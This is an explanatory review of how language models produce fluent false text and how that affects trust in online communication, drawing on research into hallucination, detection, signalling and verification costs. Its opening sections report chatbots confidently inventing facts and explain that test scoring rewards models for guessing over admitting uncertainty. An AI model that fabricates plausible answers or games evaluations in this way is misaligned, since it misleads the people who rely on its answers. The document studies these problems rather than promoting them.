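# Fluent false text from language models and its effect on trust in online communication

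## How language models produce fluent falsehoods, and what a fact check adds

A language model is a computer program that generates text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, draft emails, summarise news and write posts. The text usually reads well, but some of it is false, and the false parts read as well as the true ones. Fluent false text is well-formed, plausible writing that is untrue, whether by error or by design. Much of it reaches readers before anyone has checked it against evidence. Since about 2019, computer scientists, psychologists and communication researchers have been studying whether this weakens people's trust in what they read online and in the people they deal with there.

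### Predicting the next word

A model writes one word at a time (more exactly one token, which may be a fragment of a word). Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one, the software picks from among the likely candidates, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole document is the product of all these single steps. In the first stage of training, which engineers call pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until real documents from the training collection get a high probability. Nothing in that procedure marks a sentence as true or false. An invented example of what can come out:

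> In 1931 the Danish chemist Ingrid Solvang showed that bread stored beside apples grows mould about 40 per cent more slowly. Her paper in the *Copenhagen Journal of Applied Chemistry* drew little notice until a Dutch team repeated the trial in 1958, and several bakeries in Utrecht still keep a crate of apples in the storeroom.

The chemist, journal and trial are all invented, but each detail is typical of such a paragraph: a Scandinavian name, a sober journal title, a percentage, a later replication. Language models learn patterns like these during pretraining, and nothing in the wording shows that the events never happened.

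Language models seldom misspell words or leave a bracket open, because spelling and brackets follow patterns, and these mistakes disappear with more data. Arbitrary facts follow no pattern. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the difference with photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it would keep making errors if it had to name each pet's birthday, however advanced it was.

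*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that article, proves this point mathematically. It starts with the simpler task of deciding whether a statement is valid, using a test with equal numbers of valid statements and random errors. Any language model can be used for this task by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. The paper then derives a lower bound on how often the model produces errors.

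rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which is normally small after pretraining. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, since every right date has 364 wrong ones. So if the training data gives no way to tell true birthdays from false ones, a well-calibrated model will produce many false ones. The proof assumes error-free training data, and the errors in real data should make matters worse. The result implies that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

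Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues blame the errors that survive on how the field grades models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can gain points by guessing but never lose them. OpenAI published figures for two of its own models that got similar shares of questions right on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but differed widely in how often they were wrong. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 52 per cent.

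Missing knowledge does not explain all of these errors, either. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose. In their example, the biography describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, and the options are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. A model may still choose Einstein because he is so strongly associated with relativity. With web search switched off, recent GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose wrongly on between 2.5 and 37.2 per cent of the questions. In many of these cases, the same model answered correctly when the researchers asked about the relevant facts separately. The questions were designed to mislead the models, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use, but the results suggest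 that filling gaps in the training data would not be enough to prevent such errors.

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, thinks hallucination is inevitable, at least as long as models work by predicting the next word. OpenAI disagrees because a model can decline to answer. OpenAI seems right on that limited point, since a program that always replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The proof also does not depend on next-word prediction. Still, a model that declines to answer half of its questions is less useful, and some guessing will probably remain as long as customers want answers.

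### Error, deceit and polish

The bread paragraph could have come about in two ways. One is that somebody asked a chatbot how to store bread and got the paragraph in reply. It would then be a hallucination, which is a false or unsupported statement that a model produces although nobody asked it to deceive. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title. Access to the web does not always help. Shao recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which shows a generated summary in search results, presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

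Suppose an apple seller told the chatbot to make up a study. The paragraph might match the hallucinated one word for word, but it would be a falsehood written on request, and the person who sends it out would know it is false. Ordinary thinking about misinformation fits this case well, since there is a liar with a motive, but it fits hallucination badly, because the person who passes on a hallucination may believe it.

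Plenty of machine-written text is true. People write something true and have a model fix the grammar, shorten it or translate it. Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, describe a range from correcting spelling to generating entire messages, and nobody has found an obvious point on it where the text stops being the sender's own. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of social media posts about disasters, gives the example of a genuine victim who uses a model to correct or translate a message. In the tests for *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), software that looks for machine authorship often flagged human writing that a model had only minimally polished.

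### What trust is, and where a check can sit

Computer-mediated communication is exchange between people through digital channels such as email, posts, reviews, news sites and chat. Hancock and colleagues call it AI-mediated when a program modifies, augments or generates messages on a person's behalf. They exclude conversations with an assistant such as Siri, because the assistant doesn't represent another person. In practice, this distinction does not always hold, since a chatbot's answer becomes part of human communication when somebody pastes it into an email.

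Trust here means readiness to rely on a message or its sender. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, trust is an attitude that involves relying on someone while accepting the risk that they will let us down, and most philosophers add a further condition to distinguish it from the way we rely on an alarm clock. Trustworthiness is a property of the person we rely on, who must be both competent and willing to do what we count on them for. People can trust someone who is untrustworthy or fail to trust someone who is trustworthy, so a fall in trust is not bad in itself, but it does harm when readers stop relying on messages or senders that deserved their trust. Of the cases above, a colleague who forwards a hallucination in good faith has failed in competence, the apple seller in willingness, and the disaster victim with the corrected grammar in neither.

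A fact-checking layer is any step, automatic or human, that tests claims against evidence before or as they reach a reader. The model's own system can include software that looks up documents before the model answers or screens the answer afterwards. Looking up documents can still let a falsehood through if the document is a joke, as happened with the microscopic bees. An editor or moderator at the publisher or platform can also check the text, though Shao points out that limited budgets, sheer volume and subtle errors such as fake citations make this difficult. Without these checks, readers have to check claims themselves, by searching for them or consulting a fact-checking site such as Snopes or PolitiFact.

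A fact check, at whatever stage it happens, adds evidence from outside the text. Close reading alone would not expose the bread paragraph as false, but a search for the journal would raise doubts within a minute or two. The time, attention or money needed to check a claim is its verification cost. An editor can check a claim once on behalf of every reader. If the editor doesn't, each reader has to check it separately, and few are likely to bother for a claim about apples.

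### Who wrote it, and whether it is true

Authorship detection means judging whether a person or a machine wrote a text, while veracity judgment means judging whether what it says is true. These are different questions, since a person can post a false rumour and a model can restate an official flood warning accurately. Even so, a good deal of research has used the first as a substitute for the second. Most experiments ask people to sort items into "real" and "fake", and *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) objects that this lumps a machine's paraphrase of a true story together with misinformation.

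Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested whether style alone could reveal both that a machine had written a text and that the text was false. They had a model add one-sentence answers to CNN articles, labelled each answer true or false by hand, and trained a leading detector of the time on the results. The detector was very good at spotting a single machine-written sentence in a human article, and it told true sentences from false ones with 71 per cent accuracy. In a second test, the researchers altered New York Times articles by deleting one "not" or "no" and adding another elsewhere, and accuracy dropped to 53 per cent, close to chance. They argue that people tend to write differently when they lie, whereas a model's style stays the same whether the content is true or false. The models date from 2019, and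 detectors have changed a great deal since, but a better detector would not obviously solve the problem, because style cannot separate true sentences from false ones if both are written in the same style.

Human readers also differ in how accurately they judge a text's origin and its truth. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people correctly identified the origin of true machine-written items 44.6 per cent of the time and of false ones 58.6 per cent. They judged truth correctly 65.8 and 75.1 per cent of the time, respectively. At least with those texts, they were better at judging truth, which matters more than origin.

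### Discernment and general doubt

Suppose a reader looks at 100 true items and 100 false ones, and believes 70 of the true and 40 of the false. After she sees a warning that the internet is full of AI-written falsehoods, she believes 55 of the true and 25 of the false. A study that used only the false items would report that the warning worked, because it would miss the drop in her belief in the true ones.

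Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, argue against this scoring method. They recommend measuring discernment, the average belief in true items minus the average belief in false ones. Before the warning, her average belief was 70 for true items and 40 for false ones, a gap of 30. Afterwards the averages were 55 and 25, so the gap was still 30. The warning gave her general doubt without making her better at telling true from false. If it had left her at 68 and 25, the gap would have grown to 43.

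The warning's effect also depends on what share of the items is false. With 100 true and 100 false items, she makes 130 correct judgments both before and after the warning. But false news is rare compared with true news, as Guay and colleagues stress. In a feed of 900 true items and 100 false ones, the same change in her habits reduces her correct judgments from 690 to 570.

Dividing the two rates instead of subtracting them is also defensible, and by that measure she has improved. She used to believe true items 1.75 times as often as false ones, and now she believes them 2.2 times as often. Guay and colleagues accept that ratios can be appropriate, and that a researcher might reasonably give one false belief more weight than one missed truth. Someone deciding whether to take an unfamiliar medicine, for example, might well prefer the second reader to the first. Guay and colleagues ask only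 that researchers choose the weights before running the experiment.

### The worry of 2019

People discussed general doubt almost from the start, and some initially hoped for a little of it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. It released the model in four steps, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model: 124 million in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the delay gave the public time to adjust to a world where it is "prudent to mistrust everything they read a little more". Taken literally, this describes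 the reader who goes from 70 and 40 to 55 and 25. OpenAI monitored public forums and found talk of misuse but no clear case of it, though the team conceded that state-backed groups would be hard to observe.

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI described Grover, a model they built that could write a whole news article, including the byline, from a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism". They estimated that training it cost $25,000. Paid raters scored articles from propaganda sites at 2.19 out of 3 for overall trustworthiness, and Grover's rewritten versions at 2.42. Raters were asked whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the result concerns style and does not show that anybody believed the claims.

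Grover was also the best available detector of its own output, with 92 per cent accuracy against 73 per cent for the best rival. Zellers and colleagues argued that releasing generators would therefore help defend against generated fake news. They suggested that platforms scan news articles on upload, much as YouTube scans videos, and have people review the results. But they acknowledged that their detector relied mainly on statistical features of the text and not on evidence. It could therefore help identify machine-written articles but could not check whether their claims were true.

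The models of 2019 needed people to filter their output. For one test of GPT-2, researchers at Cornell University picked the most readable three or four of every 20 outputs, and Schuster and colleagues discarded 29 per cent of Grover's one-sentence answers as nonsense. Today's models write long documents on almost any subject without such filtering, and many search the web and carry out tasks as they work. In 2019, people mostly feared that propagandists and spammers would use the models. By 2025, according to an Ipsos survey that Shao cites, at least 46 per cent of Americans said they used AI tools to look for information, so they could encounter falsehoods that nobody intended to spread.

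## Theoretical arguments for and against a loss of trust

Whether easily produced false text should make people less trusting depends partly on why they believe messages at all. Psychologists and communication researchers had theories about this long before language models could write a paragraph, and economists have recently added models of what readers do when writing takes almost no effort. Most of these theories are about related subjects, such as lies told face to face, job applications or research papers, so they have to be extended somewhat to cover a chatbot's answer or a stranger's post.

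### Belief by default

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people normally believe a message without considering whether it is honest, unless something prompts them to. Levine calls such a prompt a trigger. Examples include an obvious motive for lying and a researcher's question about who is lying. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) describes experiments in which an assistant poses as another volunteer. The real volunteers almost never suspect the assistant, so their detection rate is close to zero. When experimenters tell people to sort truths from lies, those people are right 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

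Levine thinks it is sensible to believe people by default. To show why, *When to believe lies* describes a world where nobody could take honesty for granted and people had to assess everything they were told. Since most people are honest most of the time, believing them is usually right. But it also makes people vulnerable to anyone who can lie without raising suspicion.

Fluent false text gives readers few reasons to be suspicious. A chatbot answering a question about mouldy bread has no apparent motive to mislead, unlike someone selling apples, and its answer lacks the clumsy wording that might give away a scam email. Good style may also make the text more believable. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown, but they accept that a professional tone and scientific-looking references can make an online source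 seem more credible. Readers have had good reason to treat fluency as a sign of competence, because a person who can write a coherent paragraph about mould usually knows something about it. The chatbot's answer reads as if such a person wrote it, even though none did.

Repetition can also make false claims more persuasive. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* describes the illusory truth effect, in which people find a statement more believable after seeing it several times, whether or not it is true, because it has become easier to process. A language model can reword one false claim a hundred times at almost no cost.

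Readers who respond by becoming suspicious of everything may be no better off. Levine reports that suspicion makes people worse at recognising truths and better at recognising lies, and that these effects roughly cancel, so people doubt more without becoming more discerning. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* describes a similar result for personality. Generally trusting people believe more of what they hear, but they are neither better nor worse at catching lies. Levine makes an exception for people who can verify a statement, know the background or weigh up the speaker's motives. They do much better by thinking carefully than the laboratory average suggests. If the mere presence of AI online triggered suspicion, his theory would therefore imply general doubt among readers who cannot check what they read and better discernment among those who can.

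In *Response*, a reply to Levine, Stel and van Dijk (2021) point to a rival to the theory that people believe by default. In the rival theory, people without reliable cues make an educated guess that a message is true, because most communication is honest. If this is right, readers should grow a little more doubtful as false text becomes more common. If people instead believe by default, they should keep believing until something makes them suspicious, and then perhaps change abruptly.

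Some evidence also suggests that online readers already lean towards disbelief. *Trusting health information* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. This is hard to reconcile with Levine's finding that people lean towards belief even after a warning. But the meta-analysis does not establish how people read at home, because a researcher's request to judge whether an item is true is already a trigger.

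### Information the sender cannot edit

People were suspicious of strangers online before language models existed. Walther, Van Der Heide and colleagues (2009), in *Self-Generated Versus Other-Generated Statements and Impressions in Computer-Mediated Communication*, cite Judith Donath's 1999 point that it takes less effort to type a claim to be muscular than to look muscular in person, so people discount the typed claim. Joseph Walther and Malcolm Parks generalised this in their 2002 warranting theory by proposing that people give more weight to information about someone the less that person could have manipulated it. A newspaper photographer's picture counts for more than one the subject posted, and a job seeker does better to link to her employer's page about her achievements than to her own.

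Walther and colleagues tested warranting theory with mock Facebook profiles on which the owner's self-description could conflict with comments from friends. The friends' comments overrode the self-description when 125 people judged how attractive the owner was. When 115 students judged how outgoing the owner was, the results fitted the theory but also rival explanations, including the tendency to give extra weight to anything negative.

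Language models make self-descriptions even easier to write, but this may change little if readers already discounted them. The greater threat is probably to trust in friends' comments on a profile. Readers trusted these because the profile's owner could not easily produce them, but with a model and some spare accounts he can now write twenty, each in a different voice. Readers who know this should shift their trust towards sources the owner cannot control, such as an employer's website or a newspaper. Hancock and colleagues leave open whether machine-written profiles will raise or lower trust. People might regard such a profile as more objective because a computer produced it, or see it as a sign of manipulation. They might also keep holding the sender responsible for the words, as they blame the sender, and not the spellchecker, for a spelling mistake.

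### When effort stops being a signal

Donath's remark about muscles is an instance of a more general theory. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how an expensive or difficult action can reveal something about a person even if the action is useless in itself. His example was education, and a job application works the same way.

Suppose a shop owner wants to hire a bookkeeper. A good bookkeeper can write a careful application, with sensible questions about the shop's accounts, in one hour. A poor one needs four hours because he has to look everything up. If either would spend up to three hours to be taken for a good bookkeeper, only the good one will write the application. The shop owner can then trust it even though she cannot judge bookkeeping. In general, the signal works as long as the reward is worth the effort for a good candidate but not for a poor one.

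Now both bookkeepers can have a model write the letter in five minutes. The bad bookkeeper sends one too, so the shop owner receives two equally careful letters and can't tell from them who is better. She isn't fooled, because she knows that anybody could have produced them. The good bookkeeper loses out, because she can no longer set herself apart by writing a letter.

Effort can also show sincerity, but in this case because people differ in what they stand to gain. An hour spent on a complaint to a member of parliament suggests that the writer cares about the matter, since somebody who sends 10,000 messages in the hope of a tiny return on each would not spend an hour on one. If a language model cuts the time to a second, that person would send the complaint too, and it would no longer show that the writer cares.

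This argument treats writing as effortless, but the little effort that remains can make a difference. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants of high and low ability who can buy AI help with a letter. The help saves weaker applicants more effort, but they still spend longer editing and checking the result. Only a much better letter might then show high ability, and only if being recognised is worth the effort of producing it. Otherwise, the two groups may send identical letters, and the employer cannot tell them apart. In other versions of the model, including one where several companies sell the same tool at cost, letters still reveal ability perfectly, though strong applicants may have to produce more than before to achieve this. Employers can also use evidence that AI cannot easily supply, such as a supervised work trial.

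*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) reaches a similar result for early careers, when work both demonstrates skill and builds it. If workers can buy AI output to submit as their own but cannot sell any, employers can still tell workers apart. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able workers buy none and work harder than they did before AI, because weaker workers' purchases raise the standard they have to beat. But as the price approaches zero, effort collapses and nobody gains from standing out. If workers can also sell output and AI is abundant, what they submit no longer depends on how hard they work.

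Neither model includes liars, so both are more informative about trust in people's competence than about trust in their honesty. Studies of a freelance marketplace offer some empirical support on competence, finding that written applications lost value to employers after AI writing tools arrived. The models also suggest that writing can still signal competence when text is easy to produce, but this can take so much effort that the job market is hardly better, as when every good candidate has to submit a forty-page proposal.

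### Readers who ignore, check or trust

Signalling models mostly concern what senders do. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, asks instead how readers with limited time should treat a growing pile of research papers. Each author has a reputation ρ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A reader gains V from using a correct paper and loses D from using an incorrect one. The reader can do one of the following with each paper:

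- ignore it, for a payoff of 0
- trust it unchecked, for an expected payoff of ρV − (1 − ρ)D
- check it and use it only if it is correct, for an expected payoff of ρV − c

Here c is the effort a check takes. Checking a paper is better than ignoring it when ρV is at least c, so when the author's reputation ρ is at least c/V. Checking is better than trusting when the expected damage from a wrong paper, (1 − ρ)D, is greater than c, so when ρ is below 1 − c/D. Readers therefore ignore papers that are almost certainly wrong (ρ below c/V), trust papers that are almost certainly right (ρ at least 1 − c/D), and check those in between.

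The cost c depends on how scarce attention is. Readers have total attention A, and each check uses κ of it. An author gains a benefit b₀ from every paper, for instance because universities count publications when they hire, and a further b if readers use it. When the cost of writing, c_w, falls, authors write more papers, which compete for the same attention. Checking one paper then leaves less attention for checking others, so c rises. With the other quantities fixed, both cutoffs depend only on the ratio A·c_w/κ.

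For his diagrams Kuhle sets V = 1 and D = 2, so that a wrong paper does twice as much harm as a right one does good, with b₀ = b = 1 and reputations spread evenly from 0 to 1. Solving his equations with A·c_w/κ = 0.75, and again after a fivefold fall in the cost of writing, gives these results:

| | Before | After writing becomes five times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a check, c | 0.35 | 0.61 |
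| Reputations that readers check | 0.35 to 0.82 | 0.61 to 0.70 |
| Share of papers ignored | 24% | 44% |
| Share of papers checked | 52% | 11% |
| Share of papers trusted unchecked | 24% | 44% |

When an author's papers are right half the time, readers before the change check her work and use the correct half. Afterwards they ignore all of it, although she is just as reliable as before. When an author's papers are right three times out of four, readers go from checking his work and discarding the wrong quarter to accepting everything he writes.

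There are 4.7 times as many papers as before, but readers still check the same number. As the effort of writing a paper approaches zero, both cutoffs approach D/(V + D), which is two-thirds in this example, and the share of papers that readers check approaches zero. Readers then decide whether to use a paper based only on who wrote it.

Kuhle's model concerns research papers and contains no data. He cites an experiment on peer review from before ChatGPT, in which 23 per cent of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it carried only the name of its Nobel laureate co-author. The figure rose to 48 per cent when the paper was anonymous and 65 per cent when it carried only the name of a junior co-author. The experiment shows that names matter to busy readers, but not that they matter more when text takes little effort to write.

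Applying the model to posts and emails takes some care, because its readers know every author's reputation exactly, while many people online have no reputation that a stranger could look up. Reputations in the model are also fixed. In reality they depend on somebody checking an author's earlier work, and if nobody checks established authors any more, their reputations will gradually stop reflecting how reliable they are. Kuhle mentions that a reputation may rest on work published before the flood of AI papers, but this doesn't explain how a newcomer would earn one.

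In this model, readers believe a larger share of papers without checking than they did before, but they also dismiss a larger share unread, so the change is not exactly a loss of trust. If the same thing happened online, a survey of people's trust in "information on the internet" might find no change, even though honest strangers found it much harder to get others to read what they wrote.

### One false message in three

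The same payoffs apply in a simpler case, where a reader receives messages from strangers, cannot tell true ones from false ones and has no time to check any. If 30 of 100 messages are false, she gains 70 and loses 60 by believing them all, a net gain of 10. If 34 are false, she gains 66 and loses 68. Once more than a third are false, she does best to ignore every message, including the true ones.

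The share of false messages at which trusting messages stops being worthwhile depends on the stakes. If a false message does as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is one half. If a false message does nine times as much harm, as bad advice about medicines might, the threshold is one in ten. When readers stop trusting messages, the senders of true ones lose out even if nobody ever believes a false one. For example, a disaster victim's request for help may be ignored if readers have concluded that too many such posts are fake.

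Readers do not have to treat all strangers alike. They may recognise a friend of a friend, or notice that a post contains a photograph of their own street, and such clues let them judge a message separately from the rest. The argument for a loss of trust applies only to the extent that these clues are missing or a model can imitate them. Readers also need a rough idea of how many messages are false. If alarming news stories lead them to overestimate the number, they will ignore people they should have believed.

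*Real Fakes*, a philosophical paper on online misinformation, describes two kinds of damage that apply to fluent false text. Besides leading people to believe false things, fakes can stop them from believing true ones. Fakes can also undermine knowledge even when a belief is true. Someone who believes a genuine message in an inbox full of equally convincing fakes seems to be right partly by luck.

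### The liar's dividend

General doubt can also help people who have never fabricated anything. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, someone caught by genuine evidence can escape blame by calling it fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*, a 2019 article about AI-generated video and audio.

Suppose a leaked email shows a mayor accepting a bribe, and she claims it is forged. If 95 of every 100 such leaks have been genuine, people are unlikely to believe her. If forgery has become so common that only 60 in 100 are genuine, a reasonable person has real doubts, and a guilty mayor benefits from forgeries that other people made. An innocent mayor also benefits, as she should. But both would say the email is forged, so the denial doesn't help the public tell whether it is.

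In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini argues that recordings help keep people's testimony honest because a witness knows that a recording might turn up and contradict her. This argument applies only partly to text. Documents can have the same effect, but typed messages were always easy to forge, and few people would have regarded a screenshot of one as conclusive. With a language model, a forger who once had to write a single incriminating email can now produce a whole correspondence in the supposed sender's style, including the routine messages that a real one would contain.

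Simon, Altay and Mercier doubt that technology is the main factor in whether people can dismiss real evidence as fake. They point out that plausible fakes have existed for decades, and that Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape without needing a new technology to blame. They argue that whether such a denial works depends mainly on partisanship and on how much people already trust the person making it. They accept that limited evidence suggests these denials have some effect for politicians, which later experiments have examined directly.

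### Why the fears may be overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue more broadly that readers' demand limits the effect of misinformation. A false article has no effect until somebody sees it, and people have limited attention. The internet already contained far more misinformation than anyone could read, and much of it was free, while good journalism is often behind a paywall. Yet the average user consumed very little misinformation. A small group of very active people consumed most of it, and they differed from other users in their low trust in institutions or strong partisanship, not in their access. Similarly, conspiracy theories are easy to find in every country but are more popular where corruption is worse. If demand is the limit, producing a thousand times more false articles should have little effect on how many of them people read and believe.

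They also respond to the worry that AI will make misinformation more persuasive. Reliable news has a far larger audience, and AI can help journalists too, so false content would gain the upper hand only if AI increased its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable content. They know of no argument for so large an imbalance. On messages tailored to individuals, they argue that reaching people is the expensive part and that political messages have small effects even when a campaign targets them carefully. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay apply the same judgment to voting.

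These are good reasons to doubt that more propaganda means proportionally more believers. Simon, Altay and Mercier concede that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and that the effects could be larger elsewhere. A more serious gap is their treatment of hallucination, meaning plausible errors by chatbots. They mention it as a fourth worry but set it aside because the tools keep changing and they see no clear way for honest users' mistakes to spread and do great harm. But the argument from demand applies only when readers want the kind of falsehood on offer. Someone who asks a chatbot how to store bread wants a true answer, so if the answer is false, she has consumed misinformation she didn't want. This exception was perhaps minor in 2023, but it covers much more reading now that so many people use AI to look things up.

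Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, makes a different argument against the alarm. He argues that people trusted photographs and videos because photographers, editors and publishers followed rules and punished those who broke them, not because faking was difficult. Someone who thinks "if that had happened, I would have heard about it" relies on newspapers and gossip in a similar way, without trusting any one person. On this view, fakes weaken such a practice but do not destroy it unless people stop enforcing the rules.

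His historical examples come from photography. William Mumler sold photographs of sitters with ghosts, which he made by exposing a plate more than once, and in 1869 a New York newspaper asked who could now trust the accuracy of a photograph. In 1871 Eugène Appert sold pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune that he had assembled from posed actors and pasted heads. In 1898 an editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody "fakes".

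The closest example to fluent false text is ordinary American reporting in the 1880s, when journalists commonly added invented details to give a story colour and "fake" was a neutral word for the technique. By the late 1890s they had built a professional identity around sticking to facts, and "faker" had become an insult. Press photographers later made the same change. Habgood-Coote concludes that changes in behaviour did as much as changes in equipment to make such material trustworthy.

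This history makes it hard to believe that one new kind of fake will end trust, but it offers less reassurance about how long trust would take to recover or who would be harmed in the meantime. Journalists could shame a colleague who invented things, but no profession can expel an anonymous account or someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a group chat. The history also suggests that people came to trust members of a recognised trade, which fits rather well with Kuhle's readers, who believe established authors and ignore outsiders. Habgood-Coote still sees reasons to worry, but he thinks attention to perfect fakes has distracted people from badly run institutions and from reasons for distrust that may be justified.

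Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that exaggerated warnings about AI can reduce trust in accurate news. If they are right, some of the general doubt that people attribute to machine-written text would come from warnings about it.

### When checking gets cheaper as well

Kuhle's pessimistic result assumes that the cost of writing falls and the cost of checking does not. But AI can also look up references, rerun calculations and compare a claim with a database. If a check took a fifth of the time in the example above, the fivefold fall in the cost of writing would leave A·c_w/κ at 0.75 and the table unchanged. If the time for a check fell faster than the cost of writing, the result would reverse. For example, halving the cost of writing and cutting the time for a check to a quarter would double the ratio to 1.5, giving readers enough attention to check every paper. They would again read authors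 they had come to ignore, and would no longer exempt established authors from checks.

The disagreement is partly about which is getting easier faster, producing false text or checking it, and the answer may differ between kinds of text. A reader can quickly find out whether a cited journal exists, but even the best software may have no document to compare with a claim about what somebody saw on the street last night.

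Readers might also avoid the problem by asking an AI to summarise everything written on a question, but the summary will be wrong if too many of the papers repeat the same AI's error. Kuhle models the summary as a majority vote among papers. Suppose 1,000 papers address a yes-or-no question, and a carefully written paper has an 80 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. Papers written with the same AI all give the same wrong answer. If 300 papers come from the AI, 560 of the 700 careful papers are right, which leaves 440 wrong papers in total, and the summary is correct. If 400 come from the AI, only 480 papers are right and 520 are wrong, so the summary repeats the error. The summary becomes wrong when the AI's share of papers exceeds 37.5 per cent, or 1 − 1/(2q) in general, where q is the chance that a careful paper is right.

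An AI that also decides which papers to admit can make matters worse. Suppose people write 1,000 papers with care, of which 800 reach the right answer and 200 the wrong one. If the AI's own answer is wrong and it admits only one in five of the papers that contradict it, 160 right papers get through against 200 wrong ones, and the wrong answer wins. A checker that judges claims by whether they match its existing answers is therefore easy to run but not much use. Kuhle suggests letting summaries draw on papers that have not been filtered this way, though this works only while AI-written papers stay below the first tipping point.

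How serious this is depends on whether AI models make the same errors. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots about a dissertation and got three different wrong titles, and errors like these would split the vote. Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 language models which found that, on one leaderboard, two models gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Models probably make different errors when they are guessing at an arbitrary fact, and the same error when something in the training data misleads many of them.

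### Predictions that data could test

Both sides expect people to rely on names they know. A field experiment with one newspaper has examined whether readers turn to established newspapers when they worry about AI, but such a shift would not by itself show which side is right. A better test is how readers treat unknown senders. If Kuhle's model applies to online communication, honest but unknown senders should lose readers as machine-written text spreads, even when their accuracy stays the same, and audiences should miss more of the errors that well-known senders make. If the fears are overblown, neither effect should be large. Signalling theory similarly predicts that people who judge applications, reviews or proposals will give less weight to good prose and more to interviews, work histories and other evidence that takes effort to fake.

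According to the argument from demand, false text can multiply on the web without becoming a larger share of what an ordinary person reads. To test this, researchers would need to record what people see rather than count machine-written websites. They would also need to separate the falsehoods people looked for from those that appeared in answers to ordinary questions. A large share in answers to ordinary questions would be evidence against the idea that demand limits how much false text people read, even if the audience for propaganda stayed small.

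Experiments can test suspicion more directly if they include both true and false items. Levine's theory implies that a warning about AI will lower belief in both without much changing readers' ability to tell them apart, unless readers also get a way to check. Chesney and Citron's argument about the liar's dividend implies that a politician's false denial should work better on people who have just learned how easy fabrication is. If Simon, Altay and Mercier are right, learning this should make little difference, and the denial should work mainly on people who already supported the politician.

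## Experiments on whether people can recognise machine-written text

Several arguments about trust assume that readers cannot tell a machine's writing from a person's. If the shop owner could spot letters written by a model, a good bookkeeper could stand out again by writing her own. Researchers test this assumption by showing people a mixture of human and machine texts and asking which are which. When half the texts are machine-written, guessing gives an average score of 50 per cent. Most groups of readers score close to that, but a few people do far better.

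### Early tests with GPT-2 and GPT-3

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, had 780 online workers read five passages each and rate them on a four-point scale from definitely human to definitely machine. The passages were stories, local news articles or recipes. Readers were right 57.9 per cent of the time when the machine passages came from GPT-2, but only 49.9 per cent when they came from GPT-3, its much larger successor. The GPT-3 group rated about two-thirds of the passages as human-written, and were roughly as confident as the GPT-2 group.

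The researchers also analysed 150 of the readers' explanations. Readers commented on form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as on content, and they used the same feature to justify opposite answers. Many underestimated the models. One reader thought a person had written GPT-3's story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, because a machine wouldn't understand that longing.

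Another 1,170 people received one of three short trainings before judging GPT-3's passages. Accuracy was 52 per cent after written advice on what to look for, 55 per cent after three practice passages with explained answers, and 53 per cent after practice on pairs of human and machine passages. Only the 55 per cent result was a statistically significant improvement, and it was not significant within any one genre. The trainings took minutes, so they are weak evidence about what longer practice could achieve.

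### Cues that mislead

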